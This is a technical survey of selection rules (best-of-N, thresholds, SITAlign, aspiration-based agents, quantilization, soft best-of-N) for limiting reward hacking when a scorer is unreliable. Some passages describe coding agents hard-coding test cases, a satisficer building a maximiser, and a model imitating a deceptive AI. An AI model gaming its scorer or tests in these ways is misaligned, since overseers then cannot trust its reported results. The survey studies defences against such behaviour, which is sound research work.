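| 10% | 50 | 69% | 31% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 1 | 1% | 5% | 94% |
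| 1% | 10 | 8% | 38% | 54% |
| 1% | 50 | 16% | 79% | 5% |

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) drew attention to this ceiling in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. Some people hoped at the time that a weak model could match a strong one by trying again until its code passed the tests. They had models write at least 200 programs for each task in HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. The benchmark's ordinary tests served as the scorer, and the much larger test suite of HumanEval+ approximated true value. For several weaker models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so those models could not have matched it however many attempts they made.

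Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong program does harm. They counted a correct submission as +1, no submission as 0, and a wrong submission as a loss of between 0 and 8. With a loss of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared, even though they assigned no penalty to making an attempt. With a high enough loss, the best number of attempts was zero.

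A limit of five attempts comes from mixing tasks of different difficulty, which the formula alone doesn't account for. For a single task, if a wrong submission loses c times what a correct one gains, submitting is worthwhile only when more than c/(1 + c) of accepted candidates are correct, or 80% when c = 4. The system should keep trying until a candidate passes if the share is above that threshold, and shouldn't start if it is below. Now suppose the tests are as before, but half of all tasks are easy, with 50% of candidates correct, and half are hard, with 1% correct. Of the programs that pass on the first attempt, 87% are correct. Of those that pass on the tenth, only 18% are, because nearly all the easy tasks are finished by then. A system that can't distinguish easy tasks from hard ones should stop after two attempts if c = 4, and after four if c = 1.

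Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found the same pattern in mathematics, where developers use selection to collect training examples. Human experts rechecked solutions that an automatic verifier had passed and judged 28% to be wrong on problems that needed two attempts, 35% on those that needed three or four, and 49% on those that needed five to eight. Rao and colleagues describe the typical failure as a lucky guess, with a right final answer but broken reasoning. In the last group, two language models that judged the same solutions each found fewer than half as many errors as the experts, and one found only about a quarter as many, so a developer relying on either would have badly underestimated the problem.

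Errors can also build up when a system keeps and learns from every candidate it accepts. *NOVA* (2026) analyses AI systems that search for discoveries in repeated rounds. If the chance of accepting a wrong candidate stays fixed, wrong results can accumulate faster than new genuine ones, and later rounds may reproduce the errors.

Better proposers partly solve this, because a higher p raises the share of accepted candidates that are correct, but their mistakes are also harder to catch. Iyengar measured f for 17 models on HumanEval, again with the larger test suite as true value. It rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open model, to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that weaker models have a larger share of wrong programs among those that pass. Suppose, only for illustration, that p is 10% for a model with f = 1.5% and 85% for a model with f = 31%. Then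 88% of the weaker model's accepted programs would be correct, compared with 95% of the stronger model's, which is a much smaller gap than their accuracy would suggest.

Calling more judges doesn't always help either. Iyengar compared one call to a randomly chosen language-model judge with a majority vote of nine calls. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the vote raised acceptance of correct answers from 93% to 96%, but it also raised acceptance of wrong ones from 51% to 53%. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and voting can't correct an error that most judges make. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the vote accepted fewer wrong answers and improved results by up to 4.8 percentage points.

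Whether first-to-pass beats best-of-N depends on how often the highest-scoring candidates are correct. Iyengar shows that with enough drafts, the accuracy of best-of-N approaches the share of correct candidates among those with the highest possible scores, while the accuracy of first-to-pass is the average share above the threshold. On MATH-500, taking the answer with the highest combined score from many weak scorers was right 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for picking at random among answers that the judges accepted. On GPQA, the highest-scoring answer was right only about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% for a single judge call. The scorer changed along with the rule, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that neither rule is always better.

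### Maximising one score under thresholds on others

A system often has several scores for one answer, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. The usual approach is to maximise a weighted sum of them. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) proposes SITAlign, which maximises one score and only requires the others to reach a threshold. In a small experiment that motivates the method, a reward model gave answers harmlessness scores between −36 and 0. GPT-4 judged more than 90% of the answers above −12 to be harmless, so a higher score adds little past that point.

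SITAlign works while the model is writing, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it takes ten likely next tokens and estimates, by sampling continuations, what final scores each would lead to. Write Q₁ for the expected helpfulness score after a given token and Q₂ for the expected harmlessness score. The method looks for the token probabilities that maximise the average of Q₁, minus a penalty for moving away from the base distribution, while keeping the average of Q₂ at or above the threshold. The solution gives each token a probability proportional to

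(base probability) · exp((Q₁ + λQ₂)/β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The weight λ is zero if the threshold is already met and larger if it is not. So SITAlign still uses a weighted sum, but it works out the weight from the threshold at every step.

SITAlign was compared with multi-objective decoding (MOD), which uses a fixed weighted sum. GPT-4 judged how often each method's answers beat or tied those of a baseline model. On a safety dataset, SITAlign beat MOD by 22.3% on helpfulness while meeting its target of a 50% win-or-tie rate on harmlessness. With helpfulness as the main score and humour as the constraint, the margin was about 10%. MOD did better on the constrained scores, as expected, because it keeps optimizing them.

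These results show that a system can become more helpful if it stops increasing harmlessness past the point where it matters. They provide little evidence about whether satisficing stops a system from exploiting the scorer. SITAlign still maximises its primary score, subject to a penalty for leaving the base distribution, so it still favours answers that the helpfulness model overrates. The threshold also applies only to an average, so an even mixture of answers scoring −2 and −22 meets a threshold of −12, although half of the answers fall far below it. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* leaves open whether satisficing reduces overoptimisation of a reward model.

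### Aiming for a set amount

A rule that accepts anything above a threshold also accepts the maximum. In the SatisfIA research project, Jobst Heitzig and colleagues try to rule this out by giving an agent a target to hit, which they call an aspiration. They doubt that anyone can write down an objective that would be safe for a very capable AI to maximise.

The simplest version asks for an expected total of exactly E. The agent finds one action whose expected total E₋ is at or below E and another whose expected total E₊ is at or above it. It then takes the higher one with probability

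p = (E − E₋)/(E₊ − E₋),

and the lower one otherwise, so that the average comes out at E.

Suppose a household robot should bring home 2.5 apples on average. It can stay at home and get none, or walk to a market that sells packs of three. It can meet the target by walking there and buying one pack with probability 5/6, and staying at home otherwise. The robot could also take a bus that reaches the market before closing time on two days out of three. It would then need to average 3.75 apples when it arrives in time, since ⅔ × 3.75 = 2.5. It can do this by buying two packs a quarter of the time and one pack otherwise. The algorithm updates the target in this way after every step. If the agent's model of the world is correct and the target is achievable, the expected total provably equals the target.

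This guarantee covers only the average, so a very bad policy can satisfy it. An agent told to return the global mean temperature to its pre-industrial level could meet the target by randomising between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. SatisfIA therefore uses additional safety criteria, such as how much an action changes the world, to choose among the actions that would meet the target.

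Without those criteria, the mixing formula puts no useful cap on a candidate's probability, because it doesn't use the base distribution. Aiming for a moderate score is then only as safe as the candidates with moderate scores. If someone asked for an average score of 0.825 in the payroll example, the formula could mix patch B, which scores 0.80, equally with patch C, which scores 0.85. It would select C half the time, 50 times as often as the base distribution would.

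Early experiments had mixed results. Heitzig's collaborator Clément and others adapted Q-learning, in which an agent learns to estimate Q, the total reward it can expect after each action. At every step, one version aimed for a value a fixed fraction λ of the way from the lowest Q among the available actions to the highest. Total reward rose in proportion to λ, as intended, when the agent chose repeatedly among slot machines, but not when its actions also affected which choices came later. In one small example with a maximum reward of 20, the agent earned 20λ², so aiming halfway earned 5 instead of 10.

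Carrying an explicit target from step to step worked better in simple environments, but it was unstable when the agent adjusted the target using its own estimates. An agent aiming for a set total needs accurate estimates, whereas an ordinary Q-learning agent can tolerate poor ones as long as the best action still ranks first. Training the upper and lower estimates separately helped after a million steps, though the agent still did badly on an empty grid it only had to cross. The experiments measured how closely agents hit their targets, not whether aiming lower would reduce exploitation of a faulty reward. The project has since moved from learning to planning with a given model of the world.

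### Where to put the threshold

Simon worked out the best threshold for the house seller. Each day, the seller should refuse any offer below the price they can expect to get by waiting. Suppose one offer arrives per day, equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100, and the house must sell within three days. On the last day, the seller must take the offer they get, which will be 50 on average. On the second day, they should therefore refuse anything below 50. With that rule, a seller who waits past the first day can expect 62.5, so they should refuse anything below 62.5 on the first day.

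This is the wrong method for an unreliable scorer. It maximises the expected score, and its threshold rises with the number of draws left. With a hundred days left after today, the seller should refuse anything below about 98. A system that set its threshold this way would accept only the highest scores, where overrated candidates are most common.

In Simon's account, people start with a high threshold and lower it if they find nothing satisfactory. If a system draws ten candidates and then lowers the threshold until one passes, it will submit the highest-scoring one, which is the same as best-of-10. To keep the benefit of a threshold, the system has to be able to submit nothing.

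The right threshold also depends on how many attempts the system gets. Iyengar studied an agent that wrote patches for SWE-bench Verified, with a language model estimating the probability that each patch was correct. With one attempt, rejecting patches below 0.5 cut the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the filter rejected some correct patches and the agent had no further attempt to replace them. Using no filter worked better with one attempt, a lenient filter with two, and a stricter one with four or more.

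Iyengar chose these thresholds by labelling attempts on half of the problems and fitting a model of how the scorer's errors varied from task to task. On the other half, the chosen thresholds came within 0.33 percentage points of the best ones in hindsight, while a fixed threshold of 0.5 fell short by 2.62 points. Thresholds chosen by assuming that the scorer was equally reliable on every problem fell short by 2.36 points, because the language model was more lenient on easy problems. These figures treat a wrong patch as no worse than no patch. A company that prefers no patch to a wrong one should use a stricter threshold, perhaps even with one attempt.

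Conformal calibration, a method from statistics, can limit wrong submissions without any model of the scores. Suppose a developer has 199 past tasks, each with N labelled candidates. The developer records the highest score given to a wrong candidate on each task, then sets the threshold just above the tenth highest of these scores. If the next task comes from the same population, its highest wrong score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 10 in 200 chance, or 5%, of exceeding the threshold. On the other 95% of tasks, no wrong candidate passes, so the system submits either a correct candidate or nothing. The 5% limit holds for any distribution of errors, including heavy-tailed ones, even if the system picks the highest-scoring candidate among those that pass.

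Calibrating on whole tasks matters because a threshold that stops 95% of individual wrong candidates can still accept mostly wrong ones. With that threshold, up to 83% of accepted candidates were wrong on hard tasks, as the table above shows. Even with calibration on whole tasks, the 5% is a share of all tasks, so a system that submits an answer on only a tenth of them could be wrong in half of its submissions.

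The method also depends on the proposer staying the same. Iyengar tested 19 reward models on wrong answers from two sizes of the same language model. For 16 of the reward models, the larger language model's wrong answers passed a fixed threshold more often. The difference disappeared when Iyengar reset the threshold for each language model so that 90% of its correct answers passed. So a developer who upgrades the proposer needs to recalibrate the threshold. A plain pass/fail test suite has no threshold to adjust, so the only remedy is to write better tests.

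### Could a satisficer choose to build a maximiser?

Some AI safety researchers hoped that satisficing would keep a very capable agent's aims modest. An agent that wants an expected nine paperclips could stop once it was 90% sure of having made ten, with no reason to turn the rest of the world into paperclips. Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that this hope fails for an agent that can modify itself. Such an agent accepts any plan whose expected result is high enough, including turning itself into a maximiser, which would surely make at least nine paperclips. That plan may also be easier to find than one for making the paperclips directly.

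Despite the title, the agent is indifferent between becoming a maximiser and any other plan that is good enough, so something else has to break the tie. This indifference is still a problem if one of the acceptable plans is catastrophic. Armstrong later wrote a post called *Satisficers' undefined behaviour* on LessWrong, an online forum.

One common reply is to define the agent's goal as making at least nine paperclips, worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. This agent gains nothing from a tenth paperclip, but it maximises the probability of success, so it may keep recounting its paperclips or gathering resources to guard against ever smaller risks. Another reply is to subtract a penalty for effort, so that the agent stops when further work isn't worth it. That agent is also a maximiser, and its restraint depends on someone having set the penalty correctly. An agent could also cause the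 same problem without modifying itself, by building a separate maximiser to do the work, which might keep running after the agent was satisfied.

A better answer is to specify how the agent chooses among plans that pass. If it takes the first one it finds, the danger depends on how often the proposer suggests building a maximiser. If one plan in 1,000 does this and 30% of all plans pass, the agent picks such a plan about once in 300 tasks. With a stricter threshold that only one plan in 500 passes, it picks one in about half of its tasks. Armstrong's argument is therefore most serious for ambitious targets, which ordinary plans rarely reach, and for proposers that search for whatever will pass.

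An agent that aims for exactly nine paperclips would reject a plan it expects to produce millions. But it could delegate the job to another system that maximises something else along the way. SatisfIA acknowledges this in a footnote and suggests that an agent might also need a rule against causing others to maximise, but leaves the problem outside the project's scope.

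## Sampling at random from the top fraction

A threshold on the score gives uneven protection, because the share of candidates that pass it varies from task to task. Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed fixing the share and letting the threshold vary instead. Taylor's rule, quantilization, ranks everything the proposer could write by score and picks at random from the top fraction q, such as the top 10%. Taylor described it in online posts in 2015 and in the paper *Quantilizers* (2016).

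*New paper*, MIRI's announcement of that paper, gives the example of an AI system whose task is to cure cancer. If the score counts only cancer rates, a plan that spreads some other fatal disease could score well. People working on cancer almost never propose such plans, so if the base distribution reflects what people would do, a random pick from the top tenth is unlikely to be one. Sampling this way also addresses the worry that a satisficer might hand its task to a maximiser. If one plan in a million does that, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks such a plan at most once in 100,000 tasks, even if those plans have the highest scores.

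### From the whole distribution to a pool of drafts

Let P(y) be the base probability of candidate y. With candidates ranked from highest score to lowest, the cutoff is the point where the running total of their base probabilities reaches q. A q-quantilizer selects each candidate above the cutoff with probability P(y)/q. The candidate at the cutoff gets the remaining probability, and those below it get none. When q = 1, this is the base distribution. As q shrinks towards zero, the rule comes closer to always picking the highest-scoring candidate that the proposer can write.

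In the payroll example, the top tenth consists of patch C, which makes up 1% of drafts, and enough copies of patch B to fill the other 9%. The results for several values of q are:

| q | A: a day short | B: correct | C: drops the employee | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 70% | 29% | 1% | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 2% | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 96.7% | 3.3% | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 90% | 10% | 0.40 |
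| 0.05 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −0.20 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 100% | −5 |

Nobody can list everything a language model might write, so a real system would draw N drafts, sort them by score, and pick one at random from the top qN. With 100 drafts and q = 0.1, it would pick from the ten highest-scoring. Identical drafts have to count separately, for the same reason as with a threshold. A developer could also estimate the cutoff score from earlier drafts and accept the first new draft that reaches it.

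When N = 1/q, the top group contains one draft, so the finite version is the same as best-of-N. For example, best-of-10 is a quantilizer with q = 0.1 and the smallest possible pool. If the pool grows while q stays fixed, best-of-N still picks the highest-scoring draft, while the quantilizer picks at random from a larger top group.

### Why harm grows by at most 1/q

For the full distribution, the probability cap of 1/q follows from the definition. It holds for the finite version too. Among N drafts there are on average N · P(y) copies of candidate y, and each copy has at most a 1/(qN) chance of selection. So

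P(select y) ≤ N · P(y) · 1/(qN) = P(y)/q.

Now let c(y) be any harm that the score misses, where c is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(y) and adding up over all candidates gives

E[c] after selection ≤ (1/q) · E[c] in the base distribution.

Suppose one draft in 1,000 does harm of size 1 and the others do none, so the base level of expected harm is 0.001. With q = 0.1, the expected harm is at most 0.01, which it reaches only if every harmful draft ranks in the top tenth. If harm is unrelated to the score, the expected harm stays at 0.001, and if the harmful drafts all rank below the top tenth, it falls to zero. The designer can rely on the 0.01 limit without knowing which of these is true. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems about AI agents that are part of the world they act in, compares this to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten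 apple, which is very likely safe even though nobody has inspected the apples.

N has dropped out of the bound. Doubling the number of drafts doubles the expected number of harmful ones, but it also doubles the size of the group they have to share. Under best-of-N that group always has one place. In the payroll example, the average true values are:

| Drafts | Best-of-N | Random pick from top 10% | Random pick from top 30% |
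|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| 100 | −2.80 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | −5.00 | 0.40 | 0.79 |

The right-hand column improves because a small pool sometimes contains too few copies of B and C to fill the top 30%, so A gets in. The only effect of extra drafts is to bring the finite version closer to the ideal one.

This also limits how much the rule can gain. In the earlier example with independent normal errors, the best of 1,000 drafts has an average true value of 2.29. A random pick from the top tenth averages 1.24, and more drafts will not raise that average. A designer who fixes q gives up the gains from a larger pool but does not have to know whether the errors are harmless in this way.

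### The sense in which it is optimal

Taylor proved that no other rule with the same protection has a higher average score than quantilization. Suppose a designer requires that expected harm never exceed 10 times its base level, whichever candidates are harmful. A rule that meets this requirement cannot make any candidate more than 10 times as likely as it is in the base distribution. If the rule made one candidate 11 times as likely, and all the harm came from that candidate, expected harm would be 11 times its base level.

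The designer wants the highest average score that a cap of 10 allows. To get it, the rule gives the top-ranked candidate ten times its base probability, then does the same for each candidate down the ranking until the probabilities add up to 1. These candidates make up exactly the top tenth of the base distribution, so the rule is a quantilizer with q = 0.1.

Best-of-10 has the same cap but gives a lower average score. It comes close to the full factor of ten only for the very highest scores, and it sometimes picks a draft from outside the top tenth. If scores are normally distributed, its pick is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.75 for a random pick from the top tenth of a large pool.

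Under the same cap, a higher average score can come with a lower average true value. In the payroll example, quantilizing at q = 0.1 gives a slightly higher average score than best-of-10 (0.805 against 0.798) but a slightly lower average true value (0.40 against 0.41), because it raises patch C's probability by the full factor of ten. Taylor's result concerns what a designer can guarantee while knowing nothing about where the harm is.

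Under Taylor's assumptions, skipping the very top of the ranking makes the rule strictly worse, even though the worst overrating tends to occur there. Sampling between the 85th and 95th percentiles would have removed patch C completely, but this band also contains a tenth of the base distribution, so its cap is still 10, and its average score is lower. Skipping the top is worthwhile only if the designer has some evidence that harmful candidates collect there, which Taylor's proof does not require.

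### When the score leaves out benefits as well as harms

The discussion so far has assumed that the score never underestimates a candidate's true value. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, drops this assumption. Let I(y) be the unmodelled part of candidate y's value, which is its true value minus its score. Carey assumes that the base distribution comes from people demonstrating the task, and that the average of I over their demonstrations is at least −k. The idea is that a teacher may forget to mention something important but will still do it properly when demonstrating the task.

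Suppose also that I is never above some number c. Then I − c is never positive, so the cap applies to it just as it applied to harm. Its average in the base distribution is at least −k − c, so after selection it is at least (−k − c)/q. Adding c back gives

average true value ≥ average score − k/q − (1/q − 1) · c.

With c = 0, this is Taylor's guarantee, and the loss is at most 0.01 when k = 0.001 and q = 0.1. If c is 0.01 instead, the loss can reach 0.1. Tiny hidden benefits matter this much because they can offset, and so conceal, a large hidden harm. If 999 drafts in 1,000 are each worth 0.01 more than their scores and the remaining one is worth 10.99 less, the base average of I is only −0.001. But a quantilizer may select the bad draft once in 100 times, which lowers the average of I to −0.1.

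MIRI lists a closely related weakness, which Taylor had already found, that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions have very high or very low expected value. For example, leaving home a minute later might prevent one car accident and cause another. If these effects cancel out across everything people normally do, the base distribution is fine on average, but sampling from only the top fraction could keep the harmful actions without the beneficial ones that offset them.

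Carey shows that quantilization no longer has the best guarantee if I has no upper limit but can't fall below −c. Maximising, or picking the highest-scoring candidate, guarantees the highest score minus c. Imitation, or sampling from the base distribution, guarantees the average score minus k. The better of these two guarantees beats that of any mixture. Suppose the highest score is 10, the average score is 5 and k is 1. If c is 3, maximising guarantees 7 and imitation guarantees 4, so the designer should maximise. If c is 8, maximising guarantees only 2, so imitation is safer.

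If the value of I has no upper or lower limit, only imitation has any guarantee. Every other rule makes some candidate more likely, and another less likely, than the base distribution does. The first might be hugely harmful and the second hugely beneficial, in amounts that cancel in the base distribution. Changing their probabilities can then cause an arbitrarily large loss.

Carey also warns that adding a bonus for human-like behaviour to the score and then maximising the sum can fail to give the same protection, because this rule still picks a single action. If the range of actions is continuous, each one has a base probability of zero, so choosing it with certainty exceeds every cap.

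These are guarantees, and a guarantee can be far from the actual result. In the payroll example, patch B is worth 0.20 more than its score, so c = 0.20, and k is about 0.18. At q = 0.3, Carey's formula guarantees an average true value of at least −0.25, but the actual average is 0.80. With no selection, the guaranteed and actual averages are both 0.45. A designer who relied only on the guarantee would therefore not select at all, and would lose almost half of the available value. The formula has to cover the worst arrangement of scoring errors that k and c permit, which doesn't occur in this example.

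### Mountain Car, Hopper and Video Pinball

Carey also ran what seem to be the most direct experiments on quantilization so far. They used three simulated games, each with a proxy score for the agent and a separate measure of true performance:

| Game | Proxy score | True performance | What the maximiser did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is at each step | Reaching the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
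| Hopper, a one-legged robot | Average forward lean | Staying up and moving forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | Points in the game | Points, minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | Trapped the ball |

The base distribution was a set of recordings of people playing: 901 for Mountain Car, 3,835 for Hopper and 380 for Video Pinball. Carey ranked the recordings by proxy score, kept the top fraction q, and trained a neural network to imitate those. Values of q ranged from 0.5 down to 0.01. Selection happened only once, in the training data, before the network played. Carey compared the results with those of a network that imitated all the recordings and a reinforcement learning agent that maximised the proxy score without using any recordings.

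The quantilizers beat the maximisers on true performance in all three games, but they beat plain imitation only in Hopper. There, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was clearly better than imitation, and those with larger q were about the same. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, so imitation must also have beaten the maximisers. The quantilizers' advantage over the maximisers in those two games therefore came from the human recordings, and ranking the recordings by proxy score slightly reduced performance.

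The recordings help explain the Hopper result. When people controlled the robot, more forward lean went with better performance, so the recordings with the most lean were good ones to copy. The maximiser leaned the robot far beyond the range of human play, enough to make it fall.

In theory, Video Pinball should have given the best result, because it was the only one of the three games with a useful guarantee. Only in that game did the unmodelled part have an upper limit, since the penalty can only reduce the score. But even the proxy score showed no clear trend as q fell, which suggests that the network wasn't reproducing the recordings it was meant to copy. Carey warns that the guarantee covers the ideal quantilizer, which a network trained on a sample of play only approximates. The top 1% of 380 recordings is about four games, which is little training data. The finite version for language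 models avoids this problem because it picks a finished draft without training anything to imitate it.

Carey notes that in 2017 Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch rediscovered the rule of sampling at random from the top fraction, for planning with a learned model of the world. They scored each plan by the performance the model predicted, so the errors to guard against were errors in the model.

### Where a safe base distribution would come from

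The cap is only as good as the distribution it refers to, and *Embedded Agency* leaves open where a trusted one would come from. Taylor suggested weighting actions by how likely a person is to take them. Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, considers doing this by training a language model on human writing and prompting it to describe how a good person would carry out the task. The model might instead produce the plan of someone who merely thinks of themselves as good. Asking for an unusually capable person gives better plans but makes serious accidents more likely, such as a biologist inventing a useful technique that happens to make pandemics easier to engineer.

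Sampling from the top fraction can make a rare fault in the base distribution much more common. In *EvilGenie*, the worst of the three commercial coding agents hard-coded test cases in 2.1% of problems. Hard-coded programs pass the visible tests, so they would rank near the top, and sampling from the top tenth could raise that rate to as much as 21%.

A reader replied to Jermyn that quantilizers are meant to be safer than a system that searches freely for the highest score, not to make a language model safer. The reader had in mind tasks where the training distribution is safe and a little filtering is enough. This seems right, and it considerably narrows the use of the rule. The same reader thought faults in the training distribution were a bigger problem than the loss of safety from selecting.

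A developer might try to repair the base distribution by filtering out unsafe drafts first. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, studied systems that do this and then pick the highest-scoring draft that passes. They separate contamination, the share of unsafe drafts that the filter lets through, from amplification, how much the later selection favours them. Unsafe drafts that pass the filter and outscore every safe one behave like patch C. If they make up 1% of all drafts, best-of-500 selects one 99% of the time. In their language-model experiments, too, the growth in unsafe selections came from the rising chance that an unsafe draft would outrank every safe one.

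Quantilizing the drafts that pass the filter would limit the amplification but would not reduce the contamination. If the filter passes nearly everything, a random pick from the top tenth selects an unsafe draft at most about 10% of the time, whether there are 100 drafts or 500. Rejecting more drafts raises the limit on how much likelier a candidate can become. If the filter rejects half of all drafts, the top tenth of the rest is a twentieth of the original distribution, so a candidate can become 20 times likelier than it was in that distribution, rather than 10.

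Staying close to the base distribution can be more dangerous than picking the highest-scoring draft, as Wachi and colleagues point out for a related rule. A rule that relies less on the scores benefits less from them when they are right. Suppose the scorer is right about the best drafts, so that the top 5% are all safe, but the next 5% are all unsafe. Sampling at random from the top tenth selects an unsafe draft half the time. Best-of-100 does so less than 1% of the time, because it nearly always has a draft from the top 5% to choose.

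### Rare disasters and very small q

With q = 0.1, a disaster that the proposer would cause once in a million tasks may happen once in 100,000. A system that handles 100,000 tasks a day could then cause one a day. The defence of quantilization is that the proposer alone would have caused one every ten days, so anyone who finds the quantilizer unacceptable should already have been uneasy about the proposer. This defence works if the harm from separate tasks adds up, but not if many small choices combine into one large effect, because the tenfold increases in risk can then multiply.

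Making q very small removes most of the protection. At q = 0.000001 the cap is a million, so a one-in-a-million disaster can happen every time. Jermyn argues that a small q brings a further danger when the proposer is a language model. A moderately small q picks out the work of a very able scientist. A smaller one picks out that scientist's best work, then the work of scientists better than any who exist, and eventually the output of a model imitating a deceptive AI that pretends to be a scientist. Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful.

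Jermyn also objects that the method is expensive. Finding a draft in the top thousandth takes about 1,000 drafts and provides only about ten bits of selection (log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10). A larger model may well achieve more for the same money. One suggested answer is to do the sampling once and train a new model on the selected drafts, as Carey did with the game recordings. The new model then needs its own safety check, because its drafts no longer come from the base distribution that people trusted.

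Taylor had proposed a way around the trade-off between power and safety. A "targeted-impact" quantilizer would need to have low impact only within a chosen domain and could have large effects elsewhere. Jermyn did not see how this would help, because the algorithm appeared to be unchanged. He asked readers to explain, but the replies discussed other points.

### Choosing q

Suppose the unmodelled part is never positive and averages −k in the base distribution. Sampling from the top fraction q then guarantees an average true value of at least that fraction's average score minus k/q. Lowering q raises both the average score and the amount subtracted.

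There is a simple way to find the best balance. Imagine starting with only the highest-scoring candidates and admitting others in order of score. The guarantee behaves like an average score with a fixed charge of k spread over everyone admitted. Each new candidate raises it if their score is above the current guarantee and lowers it otherwise. The best q is therefore the one at which the score at the cutoff equals the guarantee. If scores are normal, with mean zero and standard deviation one, this gives:

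| Average overrating in the base distribution (k) | Best q | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.3% | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | 2.6% | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 18% | 0.9 |

k is hard to estimate because it is the average of something the scorer doesn't measure, and underestimating it does much more harm than overestimating it. A designer who believes that k is 0.1 when it is really 0.001 will choose q = 18% and still have a guarantee of 1.4, about half of what was possible. If the designer believes that k is 0.001 when it is really 0.1, they will choose q = 0.3%, and the guarantee falls to about −28. It therefore makes sense to err on the side of a large q.

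A designer can at least put an upper limit on k by having people check ordinary drafts carefully. If they check n drafts and find no disasters, they can be 95% confident that the disaster rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 clean checks, the rate is probably below one in 1,000, and with q = 0.1 the selected candidates would include a disaster less than once in 100 tasks. This gives quantilization a practical advantage over best-of-N with a huge pool, because people only have to check typical drafts, which are easy to obtain, and not the strange ones that a maximiser would eventually find. But 3,000 careful checks take a lot of work, and the result applies only to the proposer and kind of task they covered. Checking also gives no protection against harm that the checkers can't recognise.

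### Tests on language models

There is very little evidence on how quantilization works with current language models. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared plain quantilization with best-of-N on such a model. LessWrong's page *Quantilization* describes it as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. The page lists related posts up to June 2025, and none of their titles mentions a language-model test.

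Technical difficulty can't be the reason. A system that already runs best-of-100 could switch to a random pick from its ten highest-scoring drafts by changing a line or two of code, without generating extra drafts. Someone would then have to measure how true value changes with q and N, as Gao and colleagues did for N alone.

Of the methods researchers have tested, the closest to quantilization is soft best-of-N, which draws N candidates and picks one at random, with better odds for higher scores. Khalaf and colleagues studied it for language models, using a parameter that ranges from a uniform pick among the N drafts to ordinary best-of-N. Khattar and colleagues tried it on their simulated robot arm, with 75 candidate movements at each decision and four settings between those extremes. They ran all 60 test cases ten times. No single setting was best for both safety and safe task completion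 under every type of verifier error, and they describe the improvement as modest. A quantilizer might do better or worse, since it gives every candidate in the top group the same odds and excludes everything below the cutoff.

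## Weighting candidates by score under a limit

Under quantilization, a draft that barely makes the top tenth is as likely to be chosen as the best one. Other rules make the chance of being chosen rise smoothly with the score, and differ in how they limit that rise.

### Soft best-of-N

Soft best-of-N makes each draft's odds of selection grow exponentially with its score. If the N drafts score r₁ to r_N, then

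P(pick candidate i) = exp(λrᵢ) / [exp(λr₁) + … + exp(λr_N)].

The parameter λ sets how much the scores affect the choice. At λ = 0 they have no effect, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. Given two drafts that score 0.80 and 0.85, the method picks the second 62% of the time with λ = 10 and 99% with λ = 100.

If λ stays fixed while the pool grows, the rule settles on what statisticians call a tilted distribution,

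P(y) · exp(λr(y)) / Z,

where P(y) is the base probability of candidate y and Z is the average of exp(λr) over the base distribution. As Khalaf and colleagues explain, no other distribution has a higher average score for the same KL divergence from the base distribution. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training a language model on a reward model's scores, aims at the same distribution. Nobody can compute it directly, because Z is an average over every text the model could write, but soft best-of-N approximates it without any training.

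Both N and the factor exp(λr)/Z limit how much soft best-of-N can favour a candidate. The limit from N also applies to ordinary best-of-N. The factor exp(λr)/Z does not depend on N and can be enormous. Suppose nearly all drafts score 0 and one in a million scores 1 by mistake. With λ = 10 and a very large pool, the rule selects the overrated draft 2.2% of the time, about 21,600 times its base probability. The KL divergence is only 0.19, the same as for best-of-2, even though best-of-2 can at most double any candidate's probability.

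### Best-of-Poisson

Soft best-of-N has two settings, N and λ. Khalaf and colleagues propose Best-of-Poisson, which has only one, μ. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one so that there is always at least one draft, generates that many drafts and takes the highest-scoring one.

Let u be a candidate's percentile in the base distribution, from 0 to 1. The winner ranks below u only if every draft does. The first draft does so with probability u, and the others together with probability e^(−μ(1 − u)). Multiplying these and differentiating gives the factor by which the rule changes the probability of a candidate at percentile u:

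(1 + μu) · e^(−μ(1 − u)).

This equals μ + 1 at the top, where u = 1, so the probability cap is the average number of drafts, just as the cap for best-of-10 is 10.

Best-of-Poisson is attractive because it comes very close to the tilted distribution when scores are uniform between 0 and 1. For such scores, Khalaf and colleagues found that the KL divergences of the two differed by at most 0.007 when they were matched on average score. Replacing each score with its percentile makes the scores uniform, but the rule then approximates tilting by percentile, which can differ a lot from tilting by the original score. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) states the same uniformity condition and adds that ordinary best-of-N need not resemble the tilted distribution when N is finite.

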